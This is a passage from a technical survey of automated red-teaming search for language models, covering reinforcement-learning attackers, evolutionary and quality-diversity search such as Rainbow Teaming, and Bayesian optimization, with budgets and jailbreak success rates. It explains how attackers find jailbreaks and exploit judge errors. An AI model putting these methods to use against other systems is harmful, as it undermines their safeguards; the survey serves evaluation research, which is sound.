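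*CALM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes a novelty bonus for each token. It trains two small networks to predict the outputs of fixed random networks. Their predictions are accurate for tokens they have seen often and poor for unfamiliar ones. One network learns throughout the run, the other is reset after every update, and the bonus is the product of their errors. The bonus is therefore largest for tokens that are rare both in the attacker's whole history and in its latest batch. The training objective adds this bonus to the judge's score and subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model.

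The attacker was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with only its last two layers trained. In one task, it had to write an inoffensive start to a sentence about a US senator that would lead the target model to complete the sentence with toxic text. Against Llama-3-8B, it reached a 50% success rate after about 10,000 queries and more than 80% after about 15,000. Two earlier methods learned more slowly and had lower peak success rates. One of them, the 2024 method, rewards variety between whole sentences and did worse on this task than reinforcement learning with no novelty reward.

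These results show that a weak attacker can learn to beat a stronger target without access to its internals. They are less informative about how to find varied, realistic failures. The judge only checked for words on a list. In a second task, where the attacker had to make the target name a senator, some successful inputs are close to gibberish, such as "Carper Thomas SC 92nd Congestion Communication". A novelty bonus also contains no information about the target, so an unfamiliar input may be no closer to a failure than a familiar one.

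### How well trained attackers did on three tasks

Huang and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on ordinary failures. They sort search methods into three families by how the methods interact with the target. Methods based on prior knowledge, such as fixed lists of tests, compose their inputs without querying the target. Offline methods learn from the target's replies to queries from another source. Online methods, such as a GRPO attacker, learn from the target's replies to their own queries.

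Huang and colleagues compared the families on three tasks. The first used the 73 questions on abandoned answers from MT-Bench-101. The second used 20 conversations in which a user states a preference, such as a shellfish allergy, and the attacker tries to get the target to ignore that preference without asking it to. The third was jailbreaking, with 574 harmful statements to elicit. The five newer targets were Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 (up to 32 billion parameters) with extended reasoning switched off. The attacker, Qwen3-4B, trained on groups of 32 messages for each turn.

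These are the average success rates over the five targets:

| Method | Abandoned answers | Forgotten preferences | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark tests | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Attacker before training | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline | 10.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Online, writing one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Online, writing two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

The paper's main result is that online methods average 45%, 19% and 77% on the three tasks with a few thousand queries. The 45% and 77% averages use the better online variant for each target, though the one-message variant alone reaches 76.8% on the third task. On forgotten preferences, the two-message variant is better for every target.

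The training settings allow a rough check on the number of queries. For the one-message variant, three passes over 73 questions, with 32 messages per question in each pass, make 7,008 messages. Fewer of these would be unique if the attacker repeated itself. For jailbreaking, one pass over all 574 statements would take 18,368 messages, which is more than a few thousand. The offline method used a dataset 10 to 100 times as large as those used for online training.

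#### Where the fixed tests did better

Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that fixed tests "find few or even no failure cases". This is true of abandoned answers but not of forgotten preferences. For abandoned answers, tests published in February 2024 still made Mistral fail on 20.6% of questions, but they made the largest Qwen3 model fail on 1.4% and the other three targets on none. For forgotten preferences, the fixed tests found failures in 40%, 40% and 35% of conversations with Mistral, Llama and the smallest Qwen3, compared with 25%, 22% and 20% for the better online attacker. The trained attacker found more failures than the fixed tests only on the two larger Qwen3 models, where the fixed tests found failures in 5% of conversations.

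With 20 conversations, the gap between 40% and 25% is three conversations, which is too few to show that fixed tests are better on this task. But the result doesn't show that they have stopped working. The fixed tests also needed no training queries. The age of the tests may explain some of the contrast between the two tasks, since the preference tests came from a benchmark published in 2025, a year after the one for abandoned answers.

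#### What the training bought

The untrained attacker had the same instructions and underlying model as the trained one, so the rise from 1.9% to 41.8% in abandoned answers is a fair measure of how much training improved a single attempt. It is less clear that training was the best use of 7,008 queries, because the untrained attacker could have used them to try 96 objections on each question. If every attempt had an independent 1.9% chance of success, the target would have abandoned its answer at least once on about 84% of the questions, but the share would be far lower if the successes all came from a few weak questions. The published averages are consistent with both cases, so a fair comparison would require running the untrained attacker for the full budget.

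Training has a clearer advantage when the auditor wants to reuse the attacker. Huang and colleagues trained and scored their attacker on the same 73 questions, so that score alone doesn't show whether it works on new ones. When they trained it on only one question, for the same number of steps, it still succeeded on about 30% of the full set on average. Nearly all of those questions were new to it, so it had learned something general about the target. The success rate varied a lot depending on which question they used for training.

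In other experiments with Mistral as the target, the attacker's success rate depended heavily on its instructions. The rate stayed below 10% when the instructions didn't state the attacker's goal. Stating the goal raised it to about 40%. Asking the attacker to write a strategy before each message raised it to almost 80%, presumably because short strategy descriptions are easier to explore than full messages. The rate for the same target was only 58% in the main results, so the 80% may come from a favorable run. Neither examples of strategies nor a larger attacker improved the success rate. Averaged over three targets, the rate was 49% for Qwen3-8B and 52% for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

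Longer conversations made the search less efficient. The attacker's success rate on Mistral fell as it went from writing one message to three. Huang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has trouble identifying which message was responsible for the result, and that the untrained attacker tends to press for an admission immediately instead of leading up to it.

### One pattern for every question

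Huang and colleagues analyzed messages from three one-message attackers, each of which had settled on a single pattern for getting the target to abandon its answer. Against Qwen3-8B, the attacker accused the target of mixing up two concepts and demanded an acknowledgment. Against Llama, it made the demand without mentioning the concepts. Against Mistral, it stated a wrong answer in the same form as the right one, with no accusation. For example, it said that Roger Federer had won the 2021 Australian Open.

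GRPO encourages an attacker to repeat one pattern because it rewards the average score. If one pattern works 50% of the time and another 40%, the attacker scores highest by always using the first, even if the second exposes a different weakness. Such an attacker would do poorly on the capped score from *ProbeLLM*. A developer who trains the target to resist that one pattern also learns little about whether it would resist others.

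Loss of variety is a common problem in reinforcement learning of language models. *CDE*, a paper on reasoning, describes such training as prone to "premature convergence and entropy collapse", where entropy measures how varied a model's outputs are. The average score can hide this collapse. When Burzyński and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the original attacker, two of three runs ended with almost no variety but scored about as high as runs with a moderate penalty.

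Training several attackers can restore some variety. In the experiments on abandoned answers, attackers that were each trained on a different question found different patterns, including partly agreeing with the target before contradicting it. Some of these patterns rarely worked on the full set of questions, and each new attacker needed its own training queries.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lowers the attacker's reward when a message resembles its past successes, as measured by Self-BLEU and embedding similarity. Both measures can miss a tactic that the attacker repeats on a new topic. The method also rewards the attacker for succeeding against several targets, so exploiting a quirk of one model brings less reward. Over 3,200 training steps, the largest attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68%.

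### One attacker for many goals

The attackers so far mostly learn one behavior at a time. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train an attacker that takes any goal as input and writes a prompt to achieve it. They call this *amortized* search because one training run serves many goals.

Finding a prompt that produces a given reply is harder than getting a reply to a given prompt. Li and colleagues therefore collect prompts, record the target's replies and train the attacker to work backwards from reply to prompt. Huang and colleagues used this step as their offline method, so the poor offline results in the table above apply only to the first stage of Li and colleagues' approach. In the second stage, which is online, the attacker writes several prompts for each goal, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer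 the ones that make the desired reply more probable.

DPO produced the same kind of collapse as GRPO. When the goal was to make a model produce a particular text, some attackers learned mainly to ask it to repeat that text. To counter this, Li and colleagues train a series of attackers and penalize each one for writing what its predecessors would have written. If x is a prompt and y is the desired reply, the new reward is

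log p(y | x) − λ log a(x | y),

where p is the target's probability of giving the reply, a is the probability that the average of the earlier attackers would write the prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After the first attacker has learned to ask for repetition, such requests lose much of their reward, and the next attacker has to find something else. One later attacker learned to open with a list of topics that led naturally into the desired text. The procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an older optimization method.

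In a test on 4,096 texts, the combined attackers had an entropy of 1.43, compared with 0.40 for the first DPO attacker. Their average prompt was less effective than the DPO attacker's, but the best of several prompts was more effective. The combined attackers are therefore a better choice only if the auditor can make several attempts per goal.

Li and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3.1 8B endorse common misconceptions, such as that the color red angers bulls. With 25 attempts per goal, the combined attackers succeeded on 85.2% of 3,600 goals. The first-stage attacker, which had no preference training, reached 81.7%. Pooling three attackers raised the success rate to 93%, but some of the gain may come from using 75 attempts per goal instead of 25. Since Llama 3.1 8B was both target and judge, it may also have missed errors that it is prone to making.

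Preference training mattered much more for jailbreaking. On 50 harmful requests to the same target, it raised the success rate from 42% to 98%, again with 25 attempts per goal. The combined attackers also succeeded 98% of the time and wrote far more varied prompts. The attacks transferred poorly to models from other companies, with success rates of 28% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reward used the target's probabilities for chosen texts, so this method also needs more than black-box access during training.

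Some of the same researchers later used simpler methods for a broad search. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogs more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models. Its white-box search evolved prompts toward a chosen behavior, and its black-box search generated and tested many prompts. Some of the behaviors appear in about 1% of responses to a given prompt and others in nearly all of them, so mass sampling can find many of them without a trained attacker.

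## Evolutionary search

In this reference, a search is evolutionary if it keeps a population of inputs and selects from it, even when a language model writes the altered copies. Some papers use the word more loosely. *Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes "workflow evolution", but its system revises a single plan for each test goal after reading what went wrong. That is closer to methods in which a language model learns from its past attempts.

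### The loop and its settings

Suppose an auditor searches for objections that make a target model abandon correct answers, using 20 parents and 40 offspring per generation. The search sends 20 objections to the target and records the judge's scores. It then makes 40 new objections, either by altering one parent (*mutation*) or by joining parts of two (*crossover*), and sends those too. It keeps the 20 highest-scoring of the 60 objections as the next parents. Parents keep their old scores, so only offspring need new queries, and 2,000 queries are enough for the first 20 objections and 49 generations of offspring.

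With a fixed budget, producing more offspring per generation leaves fewer generations. A budget of 2,000 offspring allows only five generations of 400, so improvements have few chances to build on one another. Dividing it into 500 generations of four gives them more chances, but each generation explores very little, and a small population can easily get stuck on a mediocre tactic.

Mutation strength determines how much of a parent its offspring keep. If an objection works because of five particular words, and mutation changes each word with probability m, an offspring keeps all five with probability (1 − m)⁵. At m = 0.05, about 31 of 40 offspring keep all five, but most of them are so similar to the parent that testing them adds little information. At m = 0.5, only about one does, and the search is close to blind sampling.

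Selection pressure is how strongly the search favors its best inputs. In the example, each parent has two offspring. If one parent scores far above the rest and its descendants do equally well, together they fill 3 places in the population after one generation, 9 after two and all 20 after three. A single tactic can therefore take over within 120 queries. Weaker pressure delays this but uses more queries on less effective objections.

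The auditor can also divide the budget among several independent runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in program search, where a language model edits code to raise a score. With about 800 proposals on one scheduling task, one method did best with 4 runs of 196 steps, and another with 36 runs of 22 steps. On a second task, the method that ranked last with one run per method ranked first with forty. A single long run is therefore a poor basis for ranking evolutionary methods.

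### Keeping the best input of each type

Ordinary evolutionary search tends to converge on one kind of solution. *Quality-diversity search* instead divides the inputs into types and keeps the best input of each type. Its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores these inputs in a grid called an archive, with one cell per type. At each step it picks a stored input, alters it, queries the target and finds the new input's cell. The new input takes the cell if the cell is empty or holds an input with a lower score.

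For abandoned answers, the rows of the grid might be kinds of objection, such as citing a false source or claiming expertise, and the columns might be subjects. An objection that cites a false source about tennis then competes only with other false-source objections about tennis, so it can't replace a weaker objection that exposes a different problem. If the cells match the kinds of failure that the auditor cares about, the number of cells containing a failure equals the capped score from *ProbeLLM* with a cap of one per kind.

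The auditor must decide what counts as a different type before the search starts, because those categories define the grid. A failure the auditor didn't anticipate has no cell of its own. A fine grid also leaves few attempts per cell, since 2,000 queries over 100 cells allow only 20 each.

### Rainbow Teaming

Researchers had already used evolutionary algorithms to attack language models when *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) introduced quality-diversity search to the field. Its main grid crosses ten categories of harm with ten styles of request, such as role play and slang. Each step picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell, favoring cells whose prompts have low scores. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the method sends the result to the target model unless it is too similar to the original prompt. A judge model then compares the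 target's reply with its reply to the prompt already in the cell, and the method stores whichever prompt produced the more harmful reply.

Each run processed 2,000 batches of prompts. The paper gives batch sizes of 16 and 32 in different places, so a run processed 32,000 to 64,000 prompts. The similarity filter discarded about 24% of them, so the target probably answered between 24,000 and 49,000. For each call to the target, the search made two calls to the rewriting model and four to the judge.

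GPT-4 judged that 92% of the 100 prompts in the final archive drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B. This is the share of cells that ended up with a working prompt; the share of all queries that succeeded could be much lower. Two simpler versions of the method did worse, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that altered prompts only within their own cells. This suggests a prompt that works in one cell is a useful starting point for another.

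Samvelyan and colleagues found the same benefit in a harmless task, searching for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answered wrongly. For example, when asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*, the model answered "USS Enterprise". Reusing earlier questions filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when each question was written from scratch, and also produced more varied questions.

A full grid doesn't guarantee varied prompts. Without the similarity filter, the success rate on harmful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells. An auditor who counts filled cells as distinct failures should check for near-copies in different cells.

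### Later versions and their budgets

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each grid cell hold many prompts instead of one, and keeps every prompt that a small judge model scores above 0.6. In one test against Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of its stored prompts worked after 1,000 iterations, compared with 36% for Rainbow Teaming. But RainbowPlus wrote 20 candidates per iteration, so it may have used up to 20 times as many queries if Rainbow Teaming wrote one, as in its basic algorithm. Against another target, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts and Rainbow Teaming collected 100, the most its grid could hold.

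In a separate test on 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus averaged an 81.1% success rate over twelve models, with ten candidates per request. AutoDAN-Turbo, which reuses a library of attack strategies, averaged 77.2%. Ten of the models were open, with about 7 billion parameters each. On the two commercial models, RainbowPlus did better on GPT-4o Mini (29.0% against 26.8%) but worse on GPT-4.1 Nano (6.0% against 20.5%).

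*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gave every method 15,000 queries. It used a grid of 625 cells whose axes are how indirect a request is and how much authority the user claims. The methods include PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt, and TAP, a branching version of PAIR. The table shows how many cells contained a failure, defined as a judge score above 0.5.

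| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| TAP | 255 | 68 | 0 |
| PAIR | 291 | 73 | 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 370 | 146 | 0 |

On Llama-3-8B, random search reached only 33 cells, but 30 of them contained failures. Failures were easy to find on this target, and MAP-Elites helped mainly by finding more types of failure. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites found twice as many failing cells as PAIR, although PAIR reached more cells overall (395 against 227). Counting cells favors MAP-Elites, however, because half of its mutations are designed to move a prompt along the axes of the same grid.

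Some methods avoid fixed categories by grouping similar inputs into *species* during the search. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared four versions of this approach with plain evolution, using ten runs of 2,000 queries each. They scored each run by the average harmfulness of the replies to its 50 best prompts. The median score was 0.80 for the two best versions, 0.69 and 0.63 for the other two, and 0.60 for plain evolution. The uncertainty was too large to rank the four versions reliably.

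The number of species was a poor measure of how varied the prompts were. One of the two best versions put almost all its grouped prompts into a single species because it linked prompts in chains. If A resembled B and B resembled C, all three could be grouped together even if A and C had little in common. In an earlier test on stored prompts, this version placed 81% of the grouped prompts with others on a different topic, compared with 2% for the other top version. An auditor who merges near-duplicates by chaining could undercount distinct failures in the same way. The 50 best prompts became less varied as the search went on in every version, including plain evolution.

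*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* applies the idea to trained attackers, keeping a varied set of them instead of relying on one.

### When every score is the same

Selection needs differences in score. If the judge only returns "failure" or "no failure", and the target has not failed yet, all the parents tie and selection is arbitrary. The search may even do worse than blind sampling at this stage, because its offspring resemble objections that have already been tried without producing a failure.

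If one objection in a thousand works, the first success takes about 1,000 queries on average, or 25 of the 50 generations in the worked run. If all later offspring descend from that objection and a fifth of them also work, the remaining 1,000 queries yield about 200 successes, compared with one from blind sampling, though many of the 200 would be near-copies.

This assumes that the first success is real. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies would produce about ten false hits in the first 1,000 queries, and the search would mostly breed new inputs from those. When the target's replies vary at random, an input can also stay in the population for many generations because of one lucky reply. Querying the parents again would expose such cases, but it takes extra queries.

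As with trained attackers, a graded score helps, for example one that gives partial credit when the target hedges. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) describes a version of MAP-Elites for robots that uses a yes-or-no test for success and a separate graded score for quality. The search selects successful attempts first. In their trivia task, Samvelyan and colleagues gave a score of 0.1 to a question that the target answered correctly if the question's cell was empty, so that the question could serve as a parent.

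Scores can also tie at the top of the scale. When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced their pairwise judge with a safety classifier's score, the search soon reached the maximum of 1.0 and rarely updated the archive afterwards. Its results were better when scored by that classifier but worse when evaluated with GPT-4, which suggests that the search exploited the classifier's errors. A pairwise judge can still rank two replies that would both get the maximum score.

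### Language models as mutators

Random word swaps often produce a broken sentence or one that means the same as before, and testing each one takes a query. A language model can change most of an objection's wording while keeping its tactic, or apply the tactic to a new subject. This makes more of the offspring worth testing, but writing them takes more compute.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured token use in program search. One evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while writing a program from scratch used 4,000 to 6,000. Evolution used more because the model has to read the program it is editing and some of the archive. With equal numbers of proposals, the best program from evolution scored 9% higher on average than the best from independent sampling. With equal numbers of tokens, it scored 7% higher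 on average. This equal-token lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. It was 23–28% in the other three, which were all on one geometry problem where editing a good program kept improving it.

The highest-scoring programs also needed checking by hand or by a stricter test. One appeared to score five times as high as independent sampling, but it had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick.

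Other program-search results are mixed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared several evolutionary systems with two simple sampling methods in four domains, and at least one of the simple methods matched or beat an evolutionary system in every domain. But in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which searched for programs to manage mobile networks, evolution kept improving over 64 proposals, while prompting alone improved little after the first few.

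These experiments looked for one excellent program, so they don't show how many distinct failures an auditor would find. When queries to the target are limited, a mutator that uses six times as many tokens can still be worthwhile if it makes better use of each query.

### How much mutation adds

The framework that Wei and colleagues published in December 2025 combines evolution with carefully chosen starting prompts. A language model writes more prompts for each of six failure categories, and mutation then produces variants. With a limit of 1,000 prompts, the framework found 47 expert-confirmed failures in GPT-OSS-20B. With the same limit, an automated prompt generator called AdvPrompter found 23, fixed templates 18, human experts 12 and random generation 5.

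The ablations, which remove or add one component at a time, give two different estimates of mutation's contribution. Removing mutation from the full framework reduced the number of failures found from 47 to 35. But when Wei and colleagues built the framework up step by step, it found 42 failures before they added mutation, and only 5 more afterward. The two versions without mutation appear to have the same components, so the difference is hard to explain. On these figures, mutation accounts for roughly a tenth to a quarter of the total. Removing the seeds had a larger effect (19 fewer failures), as did removing the instructions that guide the language model (16 fewer).

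Doubling the cap to 2,000 prompts raised the number of failures found only from 47 to 49, and removing the cap raised it to 52. The rules that enforce variety had a larger effect. Without the diversity requirement, the framework found 39 failures in four of the six categories. Without the requirement to cover every category, it found 44 failures, but in only two categories.

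## Discrete Bayesian optimization

An evolutionary search can evaluate a new objection only by sending it to the target. Bayesian optimization first uses a surrogate model to predict how well each objection will do, so it can screen thousands of candidates before sending any of them to the target. Chemists use surrogate models in a similar way to choose which molecules to test.

Researchers have worked on Bayesian optimization since the 1960s, mainly for problems where each evaluation is slow or expensive. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, writes that most successful applications have at most 20 numerical inputs and allow a few hundred evaluations. Audits of language models usually fall outside both limits, because a sentence has no obvious numerical coordinates and a budget can allow tens of thousands of queries.

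### The loop

The search starts with some random queries to give the surrogate model something to learn from. It then repeats four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate model to the inputs tried so far and their scores.
2. For each untried candidate, compute an *acquisition score*, which combines the predicted result with the uncertainty of that prediction.
3. Send the candidate with the highest acquisition score to the target, and let the judge score the reply.
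4. Add the result to the data and go back to step 1.

Standard Bayesian optimization returns only the best input it finds. An auditor instead keeps every failure found during the search, and this affects which acquisition score works well.

### Predicting the score of an untried input

The usual surrogate model is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the scores of all possible inputs as correlated, normally distributed random variables. A function called the *kernel* sets the correlations, which are high for similar inputs and close to zero for unrelated ones.

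After some queries, the prediction for an untried input x is again a normal distribution, known as the posterior. Its mean starts at the score expected before any queries, and moves toward the results of similar inputs. Its variance starts at a fixed value and shrinks more if the search has already tried similar inputs. In symbols,

μ(x) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k,

where m and s² are the mean and variance before any queries, y is the list of past scores, k lists the covariances between x and each past input, and K is the table of covariances among the past inputs.

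With a single past query, these reduce to a mean of m + ρ(y − m) and a standard deviation of s√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two inputs. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, anything above 0 counts as a failure, m is −0.5 and s is 0.5. An objection that cites a false newspaper report scores −0.1, which is nearly a failure. If another objection that cites a false source has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, its predicted mean rises to −0.18 and its standard deviation falls to 0.30. For an objection that claims expertise, with ρ = 0.1, the mean and standard deviation hardly change, at −0.46 and 0.50.

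A Gaussian process can make some use of a run of equal scores, which would give a GRPO attacker or an evolutionary search no signal. Its uncertainty shrinks around inputs already tried, so the search moves elsewhere. This helps only a little when the input space is very large, since a few hundred failed attempts rule out only a small part of it.

### Expected improvement

The most common acquisition score is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If b is the best score and z = (μ − b)/σ, then

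EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.

Suppose b = 0. Candidate A has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so z = −0.4 and its expected improvement is −0.2 × 0.345 + 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.115. Candidate B has a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so z = −0.5 and its expected improvement is 0.020. The search therefore queries A, although B has the higher predicted score.

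The two candidates are about equally likely to be failures (34% for A and 31% for B). A has the higher expected improvement because it might beat the best score by a wide margin. That margin matters to an engineer who wants one excellent design, but not to an auditor counting failures.

The mismatch gets worse once the search has found a severe failure. Suppose b has risen to 0.8, and candidate C has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. C is 99.9% likely to be a failure, but it will almost never beat 0.8, so its expected improvement is about 0.000000005. A's is 0.004, so the search would query A. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, by Deokjae Lee and colleagues, avoids this by capping b at 0 for the judge's score. C's expected improvement is then 0.300, so the search queries C. Very small values can also cause numerical problems. *Joint Parameter and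 State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on manufacturing, describes a more stable version that uses the logarithm of expected improvement.

Another acquisition score is the upper confidence bound, μ + βσ, which appears in *DRO-InstructZero* (2025), a paper on improving prompts. The auditor chooses β, and a higher value favors uncertain candidates. The search picks A over B only if β is above 0.375. *ProEval*, by Huang and colleagues, uses a rule designed for finding failures. It keeps only the candidates whose upper confidence bound reaches the failure threshold, and queries the most uncertain of them.

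Expected improvement considers only the next query. Frazier notes that it is optimal when one query remains, but not necessarily when there are many. The basic version also assumes that an input always gets the same score, so it never tries an input twice. If the target's replies vary at random, the surrogate model needs a noise term. *Thinking inside the box* (2022), another tutorial, warns that more sophisticated acquisition scores outperform expected improvement on noisy problems. Broadwater and Broadwater rank the prompts that have passed a few tries by predicted risk, then use the remaining queries to repeat the riskiest.

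### Handling text

A kernel needs a measure of how similar two sentences are. Lee and colleagues base theirs on sentence embeddings, the vectors described earlier for measuring variety. They give each number in the vector its own weight and learn the weights from past queries.

The search also needs a list of candidates, because it can't compute an acquisition score for every possible sentence. The simplest solution is a fixed *pool* of inputs, which people or a language model write in advance. In the running example, a language model could write 100,000 objections without sending any of them to the target. The search then picks only from the pool, so it can't find a failure that the pool doesn't contain.

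To reach inputs outside the pool, Lee and colleagues change up to three words in a pool sentence. A small language model generates up to 40 replacements for each word. With 40 replacements per word, a twelve-word sentence has about 14 million versions with exactly three words changed, which is too many to score. The search therefore changes one word at a time, keeping the change with the highest expected improvement at each step.

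This version uses one Gaussian process to select a sentence from the pool, by predicting how high each could score after editing, and a second to select the edits, by predicting the score of each edited version. It sends only the final edited sentence to the target, so it can make hundreds of predictions for each query.

To keep the failures varied, Lee and colleagues maximize

f(u) − λ · Self-BLEU(failures found so far, plus u),

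where f(u) is the judge's score for input u. The search has to predict the first term, but it can compute the second from the text alone, without a query. The penalty therefore lowers a candidate's predicted mean and leaves its uncertainty unchanged. The weight λ rises by 1% at a step when the failures found so far overlap too much, and falls when they overlap less than required. The penalty discourages repeated wording, but not repeated tactics.

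### The cost of fitting the model

Fitting a Gaussian process to n past queries usually involves inverting the n × n matrix K, which takes time proportional to n³. Fitting 20,000 queries therefore takes 8,000 times as long as fitting 1,000.

Lee and colleagues reduce computation in two ways. They fit the model to at most 1,000 past queries, chosen one at a time so that each is as different as possible from those already chosen. They also send queries in batches of ten, which cuts the number of refits in a 20,000-query search from almost 20,000 to about 2,000. To avoid batches of near-identical sentences, they build each batch from the 200 candidates with the highest acquisition scores and favor combinations whose results are hard to predict from one another. On one pool of 116,000 sentences, a full search on a single GPU took 3 hours without edits and 13 hours with them.

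The drawback is that by the end of the search, each fit leaves out 95% of the past queries. *ProEval* (Huang et al.) describes an alternative, a simpler kernel for which the compute needed for a fit depends mainly on the length of the embedding. Each new query then requires only a small update.

### Results on early chatbots

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues searched a million sentences written by the language model Bloom for ones that made BlenderBot-3B, an early open chatbot, give offensive replies. Each method made 20,000 queries, and a classifier trained on adversarial conversations scored the replies. The results for the Bayesian methods are averages over three runs.

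The methods used different amounts of information. Some also used the classifier to score every sentence in the pool for offensiveness before the search. Two competing methods used the target's replies to the entire pool. One put successful examples into a language model's prompt, and the other fine-tuned a language model on them. The table combines the success rates with the paper's description of the information available to each method.

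| Method | Queries to the target | Calls to the classifier | Share of the 20,000 scored queries that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.8% |
| Bayesian choice from the pool | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10.3% |
| Bayesian choice with word edits | 20,000 | 20,000 | 39.1% |
| Most offensive pool sentences | 20,000 | 1,020,000 | 7.8% |
| Bayesian choice, using offensiveness scores | 20,000 | 1,020,000 | 12.4% |
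| Bayesian choice with edits, using offensiveness scores | 20,000 | 1,020,000 | 41.2% |
| Prompting with successful examples | 1,020,000 | 1,020,000 | 5.4–7.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,020,000 | 1,020,000 | 12.0% |

At a random failure rate of 0.8%, the pool contains about 8,000 failing sentences. The Bayesian search without edits found about 2,060 of them, roughly a quarter, while querying 2% of the pool. With edits, it found about 7,800 failures. Supervised fine-tuning found 2,400 failures in its 20,000 scored queries. Adding the 8,000 from the pool would bring its total to only about 10,400, from over a million queries.

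Edits help partly because a pool can run out of failures. In another pool of 116,000 sentences, 1.1% of random choices failed, which implies about 1,300 failing sentences in total. A search that chose 20,000 sentences from this pool and found every failure would have had a success rate of about 6.4%. The actual search reached 4.3% without edits and 44.0% with them.

Simple rules sometimes did better than the surrogate model. In a third pool, sending the most offensive sentences first succeeded 41.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for Bayesian selection without the offensiveness scores. An auditor who knows an easily measured sign of likely failure should test it alone before building a surrogate model. In the running example, that sign might be how obscure the question is.

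Some of the failures came from provocative user messages. When Lee and colleagues removed offensive messages from the main pool and the edits, the best Bayesian version had a success rate of 15.6%, still well above the 5.4% for fine-tuning and 0.6% for random choice.

The Bayesian search's advantage does not seem to come from exploiting the classifier's errors. Human raters checked 500 queries from each of three methods on the 116,000-sentence pool. They confirmed 58% of the failures the classifier flagged for the Bayesian search with edits, but only 28% for fine-tuning. They counted 186 failures for the Bayesian search and 48 for fine-tuning.

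The experiments didn't include attackers trained by reinforcement learning or evolutionary search, so they don't show how Bayesian optimization compares with either. The chatbots tested were also far weaker than current models. The two most advanced were built on GPT-3.5. Messages chosen at random from an adversarial pool succeeded against these two 35.5% and 10.7% of the time. Bayesian search with edits raised these rates to 82.8% and 64.2%, using 5,000 queries per chatbot.

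### Choosing among combinations of instructions

A newer approach builds candidates from parts. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) combines 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 jailbreaking tactics, giving about 672 million pairs. A language model turns the chosen pair into a message for the target. An auditor could similarly combine factual questions with kinds of objection to search for answers that the target abandons.

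The method, Neural Thompson Sampling, is closely related to Bayesian optimization. It is a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that learns by trial which options give high rewards and uses their features to generalize to new ones. Its surrogate model is a small neural network with about 2,200 weights instead of a Gaussian process. It draws one random score for each candidate from that candidate's predicted distribution, then queries the candidate with the highest score. With candidates A and B from earlier, it would choose A about 38% of the time, whereas expected improvement would always choose A.

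Each trial scores 500 random pairs and sends the winner's message to the target, for 10,000 trials in total. Zymet and colleagues tested two settings, one that explores widely and one that concentrates on what has worked. These are the results for Llama-3-70B:

| Method | Successful attacks in 10,000 trials | Different requests among them | Different tactics among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 876 | 864 | 876 |
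| Bandit, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 |
| Bandit, less exploration | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 |

Less exploration almost tripled the number of successes but covered fewer requests. On the two other open models tested, it produced 1.6 and 2.3 times as many successes and again covered fewer requests. More exploration is therefore better if the auditor counts distinct failures by request, but less is better if the auditor counts them by tactic.

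The bandit's training partly carried over to other models. After training on Mistral-7B, the setting with less exploration succeeded in 25.4% of 5,000 trials on Llama-3-70B without retraining, compared with 8.8% for random pairs. The bandit also learned faster with embeddings from a model trained to place similar sentences close together than with those from BERT, an older language model without that training.

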